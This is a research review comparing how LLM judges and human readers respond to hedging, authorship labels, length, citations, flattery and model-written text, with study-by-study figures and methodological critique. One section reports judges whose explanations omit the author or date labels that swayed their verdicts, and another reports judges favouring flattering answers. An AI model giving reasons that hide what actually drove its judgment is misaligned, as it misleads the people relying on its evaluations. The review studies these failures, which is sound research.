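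How well real hedges predict wrong answers depends on the model. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted the wording of models' answers into confidence scores and calculated the scores' AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The example above corresponds to an AUC of 0.60, counting ties as half. GPT-5 mini's ordinary answers scored 0.54 and 0.57 on two sets of general questions, little better than guessing, and 0.76 on a much harder set. When the researchers told the model to hedge if it was uncertain, the three scores rose to 0.60, 0.67 and 0.81. They counted a refusal as zero confidence, so a model can score well partly by declining questions it would have got wrong.

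Models don't necessarily hedge in line with their own uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed, then compared this with how certain its wording sounded. On the paper's scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes matching wording to confidence as a challenge even for frontier models.

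A judge that can't check an answer may be right to penalise a hedge from one chatbot but not the same hedge from another, and it usually isn't told which chatbot wrote the answer or how that chatbot was prompted. An evaluator could estimate a fair penalty by measuring how often each chatbot is right when it hedges, using questions similar to those the judge will see.

None of this settles how a judge should treat hedges when it is used to predict readers' ratings. In the medical experiment, hedges lowered people's confidence even though they were random, so a judge predicting those people's ratings would also have needed to rate hedged answers lower.

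### Can judges tell how confident a sentence sounds?

A judge might penalise hedges too much because it misinterprets them, for example by treating "probably" as "I have no idea". It might also interpret them as people do but give them too much weight. These problems need different corrections, and researchers have tested for the first one separately by asking models how confident a sentence sounds.

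Tao and colleagues collected 10,000 sentences in which LLMs expressed different levels of confidence. They asked crowdworkers to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100, then asked models to do the same. GPT-5's ratings typically differed from people's by about 13.5 points (a mean squared error of 183), and GPT-4o mini's by about 19. A small model trained on human ratings was off by only about 7 points, so people's ratings follow a pattern that the general-purpose models only partly reproduce.

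The sentences in the final test came from five levels of confidence, and most were moderate or low. If the levels stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, as they do in one of the researchers' training sets, giving every sentence the same rating would produce a typical error of about 18 points. GPT-5 does better than this baseline, but not by a wide margin, and GPT-4o mini does no better.

The human ratings also varied much less than real readers' opinions do. For each level of confidence, Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by their most reliable raters. This left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. They then dropped sentences with fewer than three remaining ratings, leaving 1,622 of 10,000 sentences. Removing careless answers is sensible, but a filter this strict must also remove some ratings from people who honestly read a phrase differently. A model's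 error against the average is a poor guide to how well it would predict any one of those people's ratings.

Eikema and colleagues report a stronger result. They labelled 100 answers for how certain each sounded, and GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their labels. Their test was easier, because the answers came from a model trained to use a short list of phrases, such as "quite likely" and "somewhat doubtful", and the labels followed a fixed table that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. A rank correlation also ignores any tendency to rate everything too high or too low, so GPT-5 may put the phrases in nearly the right order while rating them well above or below the labels.

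*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that many models match people's average reading of phrases that express uncertainty fairly well, although the models' answers vary less. But the models' readings of a speaker's uncertainty were more likely than people's to depend on whether they themselves judged the statement to be true.

This confusion would distort credibility ratings most when answers are false. Suppose a chatbot writes "I'm fairly sure" before a false claim about a drug. A reader who doesn't know the drug can judge the claim only by that phrase. A judge that identifies the claim as false may interpret the phrase as less confident than the reader does, and so underestimate the reader's trust even if it gives hedges the same weight as readers do. Testing how a judge interprets hedges only on true sentences, or on sentences without content,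 would not reveal the problem.

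## Do judges and readers react alike to being told who wrote a text?

Readers and LLM judges both tend to rate a text higher when a label says that a human wrote it, but often to different degrees. In an experiment on health answers, both groups trusted human-labelled answers slightly more. In another, labels on badly argued news comments affected people strongly and models very little. In a third, on literary style, labels affected models more than people. All three experiments gave people and models the same labelled texts, so we can compare $\Delta_H$ and $\Delta_J$ fairly directly.

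### Trust in health answers

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and had GPT-4o write a second answer to each, similar in length and format. They showed both kinds of answer sometimes with a human label and sometimes with an AI label, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of the actual author. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers and rated them from 1 to 5 on items such as credibility and reliability, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. Every participant saw both labels, but never on the same answer.

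| Actual author | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |
| Both | 3.80 | 3.67 | 0.13 |

The paper's table and text give different statistics for this result. The table has $p=.01$ and a standardised effect of 0.23, while the text has $p<.001$ and an effect size of 0.39. The figures seem to come from different statistical tests, which may explain some of the mismatch. The table's effect size fits the ratings better, since a gap of 0.13 is about a fifth of their standard deviation. According to the text, the actual author also had a smaller effect than the label, but the average ratings show the reverse (3.85 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.62 for the professionals').

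Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, then rated the answers on the same items. All eight gave higher average ratings when answers were labeled as human, and most of the differences were significant. Sun and colleagues conclude that people and models both rely on labels. But they compare only the direction of the effect in the two groups, and a shared bias must also be similar in size.

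Participants saw the labels "Human Professionals" and "Artificial Intelligence", so some of the effect may be trust in professionals rather than in human authors generally. The trust score may also understate the effect, because the 13 items in the models' prompt include some that a label is unlikely to affect, such as whether the answer is easy to read and clearly structured.

### Eye movements and the models' internal signals

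Sun and colleagues also used eye tracking to measure how often and how long participants looked at the label and at the answer. Participants looked at the label more when it named a human source, and at the answer more when the label named an AI. The researchers take this to mean that people rely on a human label as a shortcut and check AI-labelled answers more closely.

For a rough parallel in models, the team measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the model's next step. They took the weights from the last layer of six open models at the moment of rating, divided them by the number of tokens in each region, and calculated

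$$\text{LogRatio}=\log\frac{A_{\text{label}}/T_{\text{label}}}{A_{\text{answer}}/T_{\text{answer}}},$$

where $A$ is a region's total attention and $T$ its number of tokens. The ratio was above zero for every model and label, and higher for the human label than for the AI label.

A positive ratio does not mean that the label matters more than the answer. Suppose an eight-token label receives 5% of a model's attention and a 300-token answer receives 50%. The label gets 3.75 times as much attention per token, so the ratio is positive, but the answer gets ten times as much attention in total.

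The researchers also measured how uncertain each model was about its rating, using the entropy of the probabilities $p(y)$ it gave to the five possible scores:

$$E=-\sum_{y=1}^{5}p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one score and highest when it spreads that probability evenly across the scores. Entropy was higher under the AI label, which Sun and colleagues interpret as greater uncertainty. But it can also rise because the average rating falls. A model that gives a 4 with 90% probability and a 3 with 10% has an average rating of 3.9 and an entropy of 0.33. If the label shifts those probabilities to 70% and 30%, the average falls to 3.7 and entropy rises to 0.61. The higher entropy may therefore be another sign of the lower ratings, not evidence of what caused them.

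The models also saw a placebo label, "[TAG]", which carried no information about the author. It often drew more attention than the human or AI label, so attention to a label is a poor guide to how much that label changes the rating. Trust ratings and entropy under the placebo were close to those under the human label, which suggests that the models mark answers down for an AI label more than they mark them up for a human one. People did not see the placebo, so the experiment can't show whether they do the same.

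Sun and colleagues describe gaze, attention and entropy as correlates of the ratings, not causal explanations, and do not assume that a person's gaze and a model's attention weights measure the same thing. The evidence that labels cause ratings to change comes from switching the labels while keeping the answers fixed.

### The logic of news comments

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, reached a rather different conclusion about models. They had 505 Americans read 32 comments on news articles and rate the logic of each from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. In one, a commenter argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. The five groups of participants differed only in what the researchers told them about who wrote all the comments.

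| Label | Fallacious comments | Sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 3.87 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 |

The human label raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point compared with no label, but did not significantly change their ratings of sound ones. Word order in the mixed labels also mattered. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and the reverse to mean AI's ideas refined by a person. Whatever the label, people with AI assistance had written every comment.

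GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. None of the differences between pairs of labels was significant, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that bias from source labels is mainly a human weakness in this task. They tested whether the label changed the gap between sound and fallacious comments, and report the result as partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{error}}}.$$

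Here $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation due to the effect and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation left unexplained. The value was 0.44 for people and below 0.01 for models. These figures are hard to compare directly, because the unexplained variation comes from different sources in people and in models. They also cover only the interaction between label and fallacy, which would be zero for a model that marked down every AI-labelled comment by the same amount.

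The models tended to mark down AI-labelled comments. In a separate test, labels had a statistically significant but small effect on their ratings ($p<.001$, $\eta_p^2=0.02$). The following table shows the average rating under the human label minus the average under the AI label.

| Comments | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
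| Sound | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

All six model differences favour the human label, and they still did when the researchers told the models to reason step by step or to act as experts in logic. They average 0.20 points, more than the 0.13 points by which people favoured human-labelled health answers. So the models are less sensitive than people to labels on fallacious comments but seem more sensitive to labels on sound ones.

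People and models also differed in which label affected their ratings more. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered the models' ratings by 0.16 points on average, while the human label raised them by only 0.04. This fits the placebo result from the health experiment. For people, the human label had the large effect, and ratings with the AI label were close to those with no label.

With no label, the three models rated fallacious comments 2.42 on average, almost exactly as people did. When the comments were labelled as human-written, the models' average was 2.49 and people's was 3.35. A judge validated only on unlabelled comments would look accurate but would underestimate readers' ratings by nearly 0.9 points on comments with a human label.

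### Why do the two experiments seem to disagree?

Different models are unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested in both experiments and favoured the human label each time. Part of the disagreement may be about statistical significance, since a similar shift could be significant in one experiment and not in the other. Sun and colleagues tested the models on 150 questions and compared ratings of the same answers, while Nahar and colleagues had 48 comments of each kind and corrected for the many pairs of labels they compared.

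The larger difference between the experiments is in how people behaved, and the quality of the texts may help explain it. The health answers came from professionals or from GPT-4o, and none was deliberately wrong. The most comparable news comments are the sound ones, where labels had almost no effect on people either. A human label may matter most when a text has flaws that a careful reader would notice. In the comment experiment, people in the groups with a human or "human with AI assistance" label spent about 25 minutes on average, and those in the other groups spent 28. These times and the eye-tracking both suggest that people check a text less carefully when they believe a human wrote it. Labelling flawed health answers would test this explanation directly.

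The experiments also asked different questions, which may matter. One asked about trust in information and the other about logic, which a reader can in principle judge without considering the author. But Nahar and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the commenter, and the average was 3.69 with the human label and 2.93 with the AI label. Since people reacted strongly to labels on a question about trust too, the choice of question doesn't explain why they reacted so weakly to labels on health answers. It could still explain some of the models' behaviour. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask the models about trust because they considered it a social judgment most meaningful to humans, so their data can't show whether the models would have reacted more to that question.

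The two experiments also presented the labels to people differently. In the health experiment, each participant saw both labels, so some may have guessed the purpose of the study and tried to ignore the labels. In the comment experiment, each participant was told at the start who had written all the comments, then saw that one label throughout. This might explain why the effect on people was larger there. It can't explain any difference in how the labels affected the models, because each model rated every text separately, with no record of the other labels.

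Finally, the label "Human Professionals" implies more expertise than "human". The comment experiment had no label that mentioned expertise, so neither dataset can isolate the effect of this difference. It should have made the labels' effect on people larger in the health experiment, but the effect was smaller there.

### Choosing between labelled texts

Labels can have a much larger effect when a judge has to choose between two texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and others saw swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

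| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. The human label named Queneau and the AI label named GPT-4, so some of the effect could come from respect for a famous author. The researchers tested this in models with a label that credited "an award-winning AI" and with neutral labels, and found a similar preference for the human label both times. They did not run these tests with people.

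Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify the human bias. In terms of choices this is right, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a label changes a model's opinion of a text more than it changes a person's. Suppose an evaluator gives the version with the human label an advantage $b$, and everything else that affects the choice varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the versions are otherwise equally good on average, swapping the labels changes the choice rate by

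$$2\Phi(b/\sigma)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The observed shifts imply a $b/\sigma$ of about 0.17 for people and 0.44 for models. The two groups could therefore have the same $b$ if people's choices varied about 2.6 times as much for other reasons, such as differences in taste. The same reasoning shows how a penalty of 0.2 points in separate ratings could decide many close comparisons. An evaluator who uses a judge to predict readers' choices would overestimate the effect of labels either way.

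### How far do verdicts move?

Two studies without human participants tested a wider range of labels. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. A sentence after each pair gave each text's supposed source, such as a human expert, or its supposed date. The researchers then swapped the labels.

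They define their measure, the verdict shift rate, as the share of verdicts that flip. But they report net differences, calculated as how often the judge chose the first text with the labels one way round minus how often it chose that text with the labels swapped. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, unlike in EMBER's verdict switch rate, so the true share of flipped verdicts could be higher.

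GPT-4o chose the first of two ELI5 answers 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as written by an expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 points. With "human" in place of "expert", the shift was 7 points. Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o, shifting its choices by 30 points towards the newer answer when one was labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. The same date labels shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points, also towards the newer answer.

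The preference for human over LLM labels on ELI5 was only 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Gemini. Marioriyad and colleagues report no significance tests. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 4 would not be significant even if only four verdicts had flipped, all in the same direction (two-sided $p = 2\times0.5^4 = 0.125$). The evidence that judges prefer texts with human labels is therefore much stronger for stories than for explanations.

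*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most of its GPT-4o figures are identical to those in the earlier paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence about that model. The table gives net shifts, in percentage points, on LitBench stories.

| Judge | Human over LLM | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated |
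|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

Judges also preferred texts labelled as written by older authors, while the effects of gender and ethnicity were small and inconsistent. Several of these models are well behind current ones, and their results vary so much that an average would be little help in predicting how any particular judge would react.

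Some of these preferences could be reasonable if the labels were true. An expert is more likely to explain something correctly, and a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date. This reasoning hardly applies to a short story, because the date is weak evidence of its quality. Neither study had human participants, so neither shows whether readers' judgments would shift less, more or by the same amount.

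### Do judges mention the label?

Both studies also asked judges to give a short reason for each verdict, then counted how often the reasons mentioned the label. In *The Silent Judge*, none did, for any label, dataset or model. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

A candid judge should mention the label in some of the cases where it changed the verdict. If swapping two labels changes 16 of 100 verdicts, the other 84 may well rest on the texts alone, and the judge could explain those without referring to the label. Never mentioning the label is therefore meaningful evidence that a judge isn't candid when the shift is 30 points, but very weak evidence when it is 4.

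Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges and found more variation. The judges' explanations mentioned the human and LLM labels at most 2% of the time. But on ELI5, 57% of Qwen3's explanations and 46% of Gemma's mentioned the date, and both models still favoured the newer answer by more than 30 points. Qwen3's explanations mentioned the author's education 76% of the time on ELI5 but only 13% of the time on LitBench, where this label shifted its verdicts by 74 points.

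A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdicts. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by a net of only 3 points. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore unreliable evidence of whether the label affected the verdict. An evaluator can learn more by swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts. Hiding the labels would prevent the effect, but a judge that doesn't receive them can't predict how readers who see them will respond.

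Judges are more open about being influenced by some other cues. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. Perhaps a citation seems like a legitimate reason to prefer an answer, while an author's identity does not.

People may be no better than LLM judges at reporting what influenced a particular rating. In the comment experiment, 348 of the 505 participants ranked human-written comments first, so many knew that they generally preferred them. But participants who saw the human label were about as confident in their ratings of fallacious comments as those who saw the AI label, even though they missed more of the flaws. Nahar and colleagues did not ask participants to explain individual ratings, so it is unclear whether they would have mentioned the label more often than the judges did.

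## Do citations, length and polish sway judges as they sway readers?

A text's presentation sways LLM judges as well as human readers, but often to a different degree or in the opposite direction. When two answers differ mainly in padding, people tend to prefer the shorter one, while reward models tend to prefer the longer one. LLM judges also choose flattering answers and model-written product descriptions far more often than people do. The evidence on citations is mixed and mostly correlational. Nearly all of these studies tested which of two texts was judged better, not which was judged more credible, so they measure trust only indirectly.

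### Five features on matched pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs for five features that are common in LLM output: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer a query, rewrite the answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the same versions.

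Let $m_i$ be 1 if a model prefers the exaggerated version in pair $i$ and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The researchers report

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i,\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|m_i-h_i\right|.$$

The table compares the skew of people and reward models, meaning how often each picks the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is how often a model disagrees with people.

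| Feature | People | Reward models | How reward models compare with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Reverse the preference |
| List formatting | 89.5% | 89.5% | Match it |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Mostly lack people's dislike of it |
| Flattery | About 50% | Similar, somewhat lower | Roughly match |
| Vagueness | Under 50% | About 61% | Reverse the preference |

The LLM judges also tended to choose the exaggerated versions more often than people did. They disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They differed clearly from the reward models on flattery, choosing the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

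Two graders can have the same skew and still choose differently on individual pairs. If people and reward models each independently picked the list version 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on $2\times0.895\times0.105\approx19\%$ of pairs. They actually disagreed on 12.6%, so much of their agreement on lists comes from both nearly always choosing the list. For jargon, independent choices would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs, and the reported rate was above 50%. There is therefore no evidence that the reward models predicted which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

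Some of the disagreement between models and people comes from noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement among the three people as 100% when they were unanimous and 67% when they split two to one. The average for length was 71.9%, and random votes would average between 71% and 75%, depending on how often people called a tie. The majority's verdict on any single pair was therefore not very informative, and no model could have matched it well. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because people favoured the longer version about a third of the time, while random votes would have favoured it about half the time.

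The comparisons also had some flaws. In a sample pair about exercise, the shorter answer says that exercise "improves cardiovascular health", while the longer one says that people "may experience" the improvement, so the answers differ in hedging as well as length. The printed instruction for removing list formatting describes removing flattery instead, probably because of a copying mistake. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. They were looking for a preference for vague answers in models, so their choices are weaker evidence of what ordinary readers would prefer.

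### Padding and real length

People's preference for shorter answers seems to contradict other evidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer. In an early comparison, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023, not the similarly titled 2026 paper on conference submissions) found that experts and GPT-4 both considered longer answers more helpful. GPT-4 also penalised grammatical errors more than the experts, who had trouble spotting them.

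One likely explanation is that longer answers usually contain more information, but Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which mostly adds padding. Padding is also easier to notice beside a shorter version of the same answer, and participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues saw only one explanation at a time. Readers might therefore favor longer answers when rating them singly but shorter ones when comparing them. If so, an evaluator would need to test a judge in the format that readers will see.

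Ordinary users voting on real answers also favour length. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous chatbots, most of which could search the web. They estimated the probability that a user prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\beta d)}},$$

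where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $d$ is the normalised difference between the answers on some feature, and $\beta$ is the weight of that feature. For length, $\beta$ was 0.334. Between two equally strong chatbots, a difference of one unit would give the longer answer a 58% chance of winning. The weight was less than half as large for simple factual questions, where extra length is less likely to be useful.

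Expert readers vary more in how much they favour longer answers, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026). The study used four open models to judge scientific answers that researchers had already compared, drawn from two datasets, SciArena (12,249 comparisons) and ResearchQA (169). In SciArena, the researchers' votes had no significant relationship with length, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly favoured longer answers. In ResearchQA, researchers were 21.4 percentage points more likely to prefer an answer that was one standard deviation longer, compared with 5.9 to 11.2 points for Llama 3.3, Gemma and Qwen. Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge answers, showed no significant preference for length in either dataset.

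So the same judges overreacted to length in one dataset and underreacted in the other. The ResearchQA result may not reflect length alone, because every comparison was between the same two chatbots. If one of them usually wrote longer answers, the estimate for length would also include anything else that people liked about that chatbot. Still, subtracting a fixed amount for length from a judge's scores would improve its match with readers in the first dataset and worsen it in the second.

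### Citations that do not support the claim

Users in Search Arena also preferred answers with more citations ($\beta=0.209$). To test whether relevance mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used an LLM to split answers from about 800 conversations into claims and check each claim against the page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

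This is plausible, but the votes can't establish it. An answer with many irrelevant citations probably makes many claims, and users may like it because it covers more. The "irrelevant" category also includes links to tangentially related pages and links for claims that go slightly beyond their source, and some users could still find these useful. An experiment that replaced relevant links with irrelevant ones, while keeping the answer's text the same, would separate these explanations.

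There doesn't seem to be a published test of an LLM judge on these votes. The closest substitute is the study by Hou and colleagues, which compares people and judges on the same cited answers. It separates the number of citations from the diversity of sources, which it measures as

$$C_D=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Eight citations to eight different sources give a diversity of 3, while eight citations split evenly between two sources give 1. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when it has one standard deviation more of each feature than its rival. A dash means that the change was not statistically significant.

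| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources, SciArena | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Number of citations, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
| Diversity of sources, ResearchQA | 11.7 | 7.8 | 8.8 | – | – |
| Number of citations, ResearchQA | −6.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Mismatched citations, ResearchQA | −10.1 | – | – | – | – |

In SciArena, all four judges favoured diverse sources about three to four times as strongly as people did. People penalised a high number of citations in both datasets, but most of the judges did not. People also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, a fault that suggests invented sources, but the judges showed no significant reaction.

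The researchers' dislike of extra citations may be compatible with the result from Search Arena. Hou and colleagues hold diversity constant, so in their analysis an answer with more citations often cites the same sources repeatedly. Miroyan and colleagues do not separate the number of citations from their diversity, so users who appeared to want more citations may have wanted more sources. The readers also differ. Those in Hou and colleagues' datasets were researchers with access to the cited papers, while Search Arena was open to anyone.

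These are correlations too, but Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the judges. They damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Changing publication years to wrong past years or future ones, or scrambling the words in titles, lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Mismatching titles and web addresses lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

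All four judges penalised wrong past years more than future years. A judge that checked whether references were valid should have penalised future years more, since no paper can have a future date. A preference for recent sources might explain this, because a false past date can make a source look old and a future one can't. However, the judges' preference for newer sources in SciArena was small and not significant. These results are compatible with the finding in *Justice or Prejudice?* that judges favour answers with fake citations, since a fake citation may help an answer if it looks normal, even though a visibly damaged one hurts it. Hou and colleagues did not show the damaged lists to people, so it is unclear whether readers would have noticed as much.

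### Descriptions written by models

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer the polish of model-written text more than people do. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend based on the two descriptions, without being told who had written each. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice for descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written description.

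| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

For products, people and models had opposite preferences. Both groups favoured GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, but the models did so more often. People could also answer that they had no preference, so the percentages may not be perfectly comparable.

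The difference for papers and films might only mean that people's choices varied more for other reasons, as with the labelled literary passages. Such variation can't explain the product results, where people fell well below 50% and models well above it. The small number of assistants is a bigger concern, because a few people who all disliked sales language could have produced much of that gap.

The models' preference is probably stronger than these figures suggest. Many of them had a habit of choosing the first or second description regardless of content. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which balances the habit but pulls the results towards 50%. In their example, a model picks the first description automatically in 80% of cases and chooses model-written text in 90% of the rest, which gives an overall rate of

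$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.9=58\%.$$

*LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a more extreme result. Experts compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems, and ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen judge gave the human drafts an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts, a gap that means it almost always preferred the model's draft. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.552), so it could assess some aspects of a review.

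### Quality, familiarity or style?

Laurito and colleagues argue that people would respond to real signs of quality in model-written text, so they treat people's preference as an upper limit on what quality can explain. This assumption is fairly sound for products, because the models wrote from a list of features extracted from the human description, and better advertising doesn't improve the product itself. It is weaker for papers, where a model might write a clearer abstract and a research assistant might not appreciate the improvement. Readers also don't always resist model-written text. In the label experiment by Sun and colleagues, both people and models rated GPT-4o's health answers above the professionals' answers.

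Familiarity is another possible explanation. If each model liked text that resembled its own, it should have favoured its own descriptions over those of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing the 21,828 valid choices from the same experiment. The results form a grid, with the five models as writers in the rows and as choosers in the columns. The extra preference for a model's own text, $\gamma$, is the average of the five cells where writer and chooser are the same, minus the average of the other twenty.

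Across the three kinds of item, $\gamma$ was only 1.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6. The models instead agreed about which text was attractive, and each chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest, but the calculations use the original researchers' public data.

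Judges may still favour familiar wording in a broader sense, because models that learned from similar text may all find the same wording predictable, whichever model wrote it. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to more predictable text regardless of its author. In another study Żatuchin cites, Chen and colleagues rewrote both answers in a single style, and the judges' preference for their own answers fell by a third to a half. Style therefore seems to explain part of that preference, perhaps because models favour a familiar style. Quality also matters, at least where answers can be checked, because when strong judges favour their own answers, those answers are often correct.

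All five models in the reanalysis date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may favour their own text more. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis by the team behind Arena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers. Twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from 2026, and most favoured their own answers and those of related models. The twelve also agreed with each other far more than with the users. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

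Part of that gap comes from users' individual needs and tastes, which nobody else can predict perfectly. When three experts reviewed 100 of the votes in Search Arena, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The two figures come from different questions and may treat ties differently, but a unanimous panel of judges seems to predict users' preferences a little less well than a human expert does.

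### Human and judge effects by cue

The comparisons differ a lot in quality, as the last column of the table shows. None is "strong", which would require many people and several current judges to rate the credibility of the same texts, with only the cue changed.

| Cue | Effect on people | Effect on judges | Strength of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Lowers preference | Raises it in reward models; LLM judges also differ from people | Moderate: matched pairs, but noisy human votes |
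| Length of real answers | Raises preference among users; varies among researchers | Raises it in most judges | Fair: same answers for researchers and judges, but correlational |
| List formatting | Strongly raises preference | Same in reward models | Moderate: matched pairs |
| Jargon | Strongly lowers preference | Close to none in reward models | Moderate: matched pairs |
| Flattery | None on average | Strongly raises preference in LLM judges, not in reward models | Moderate: matched pairs |
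| Vagueness | Lowers preference | Raises it | Fair: matched pairs, but the researchers were the human raters |
| Number of citations | Raises preference among users; lowers it among researchers | Lowers it in some judges, no clear effect in others | Fair: same answers for researchers and judges, but correlational |
| Diversity of sources | Raises preference | Raises it, more strongly than in people in the larger dataset | Fair: same answers, but correlational |
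| Irrelevant citations | Raise preference | Not tested | None |
| Damaged reference list | Not tested | Lowers preference | None |
| Model-written product descriptions | Lower preference | Strongly raise it | Fair: same texts, but only six people |
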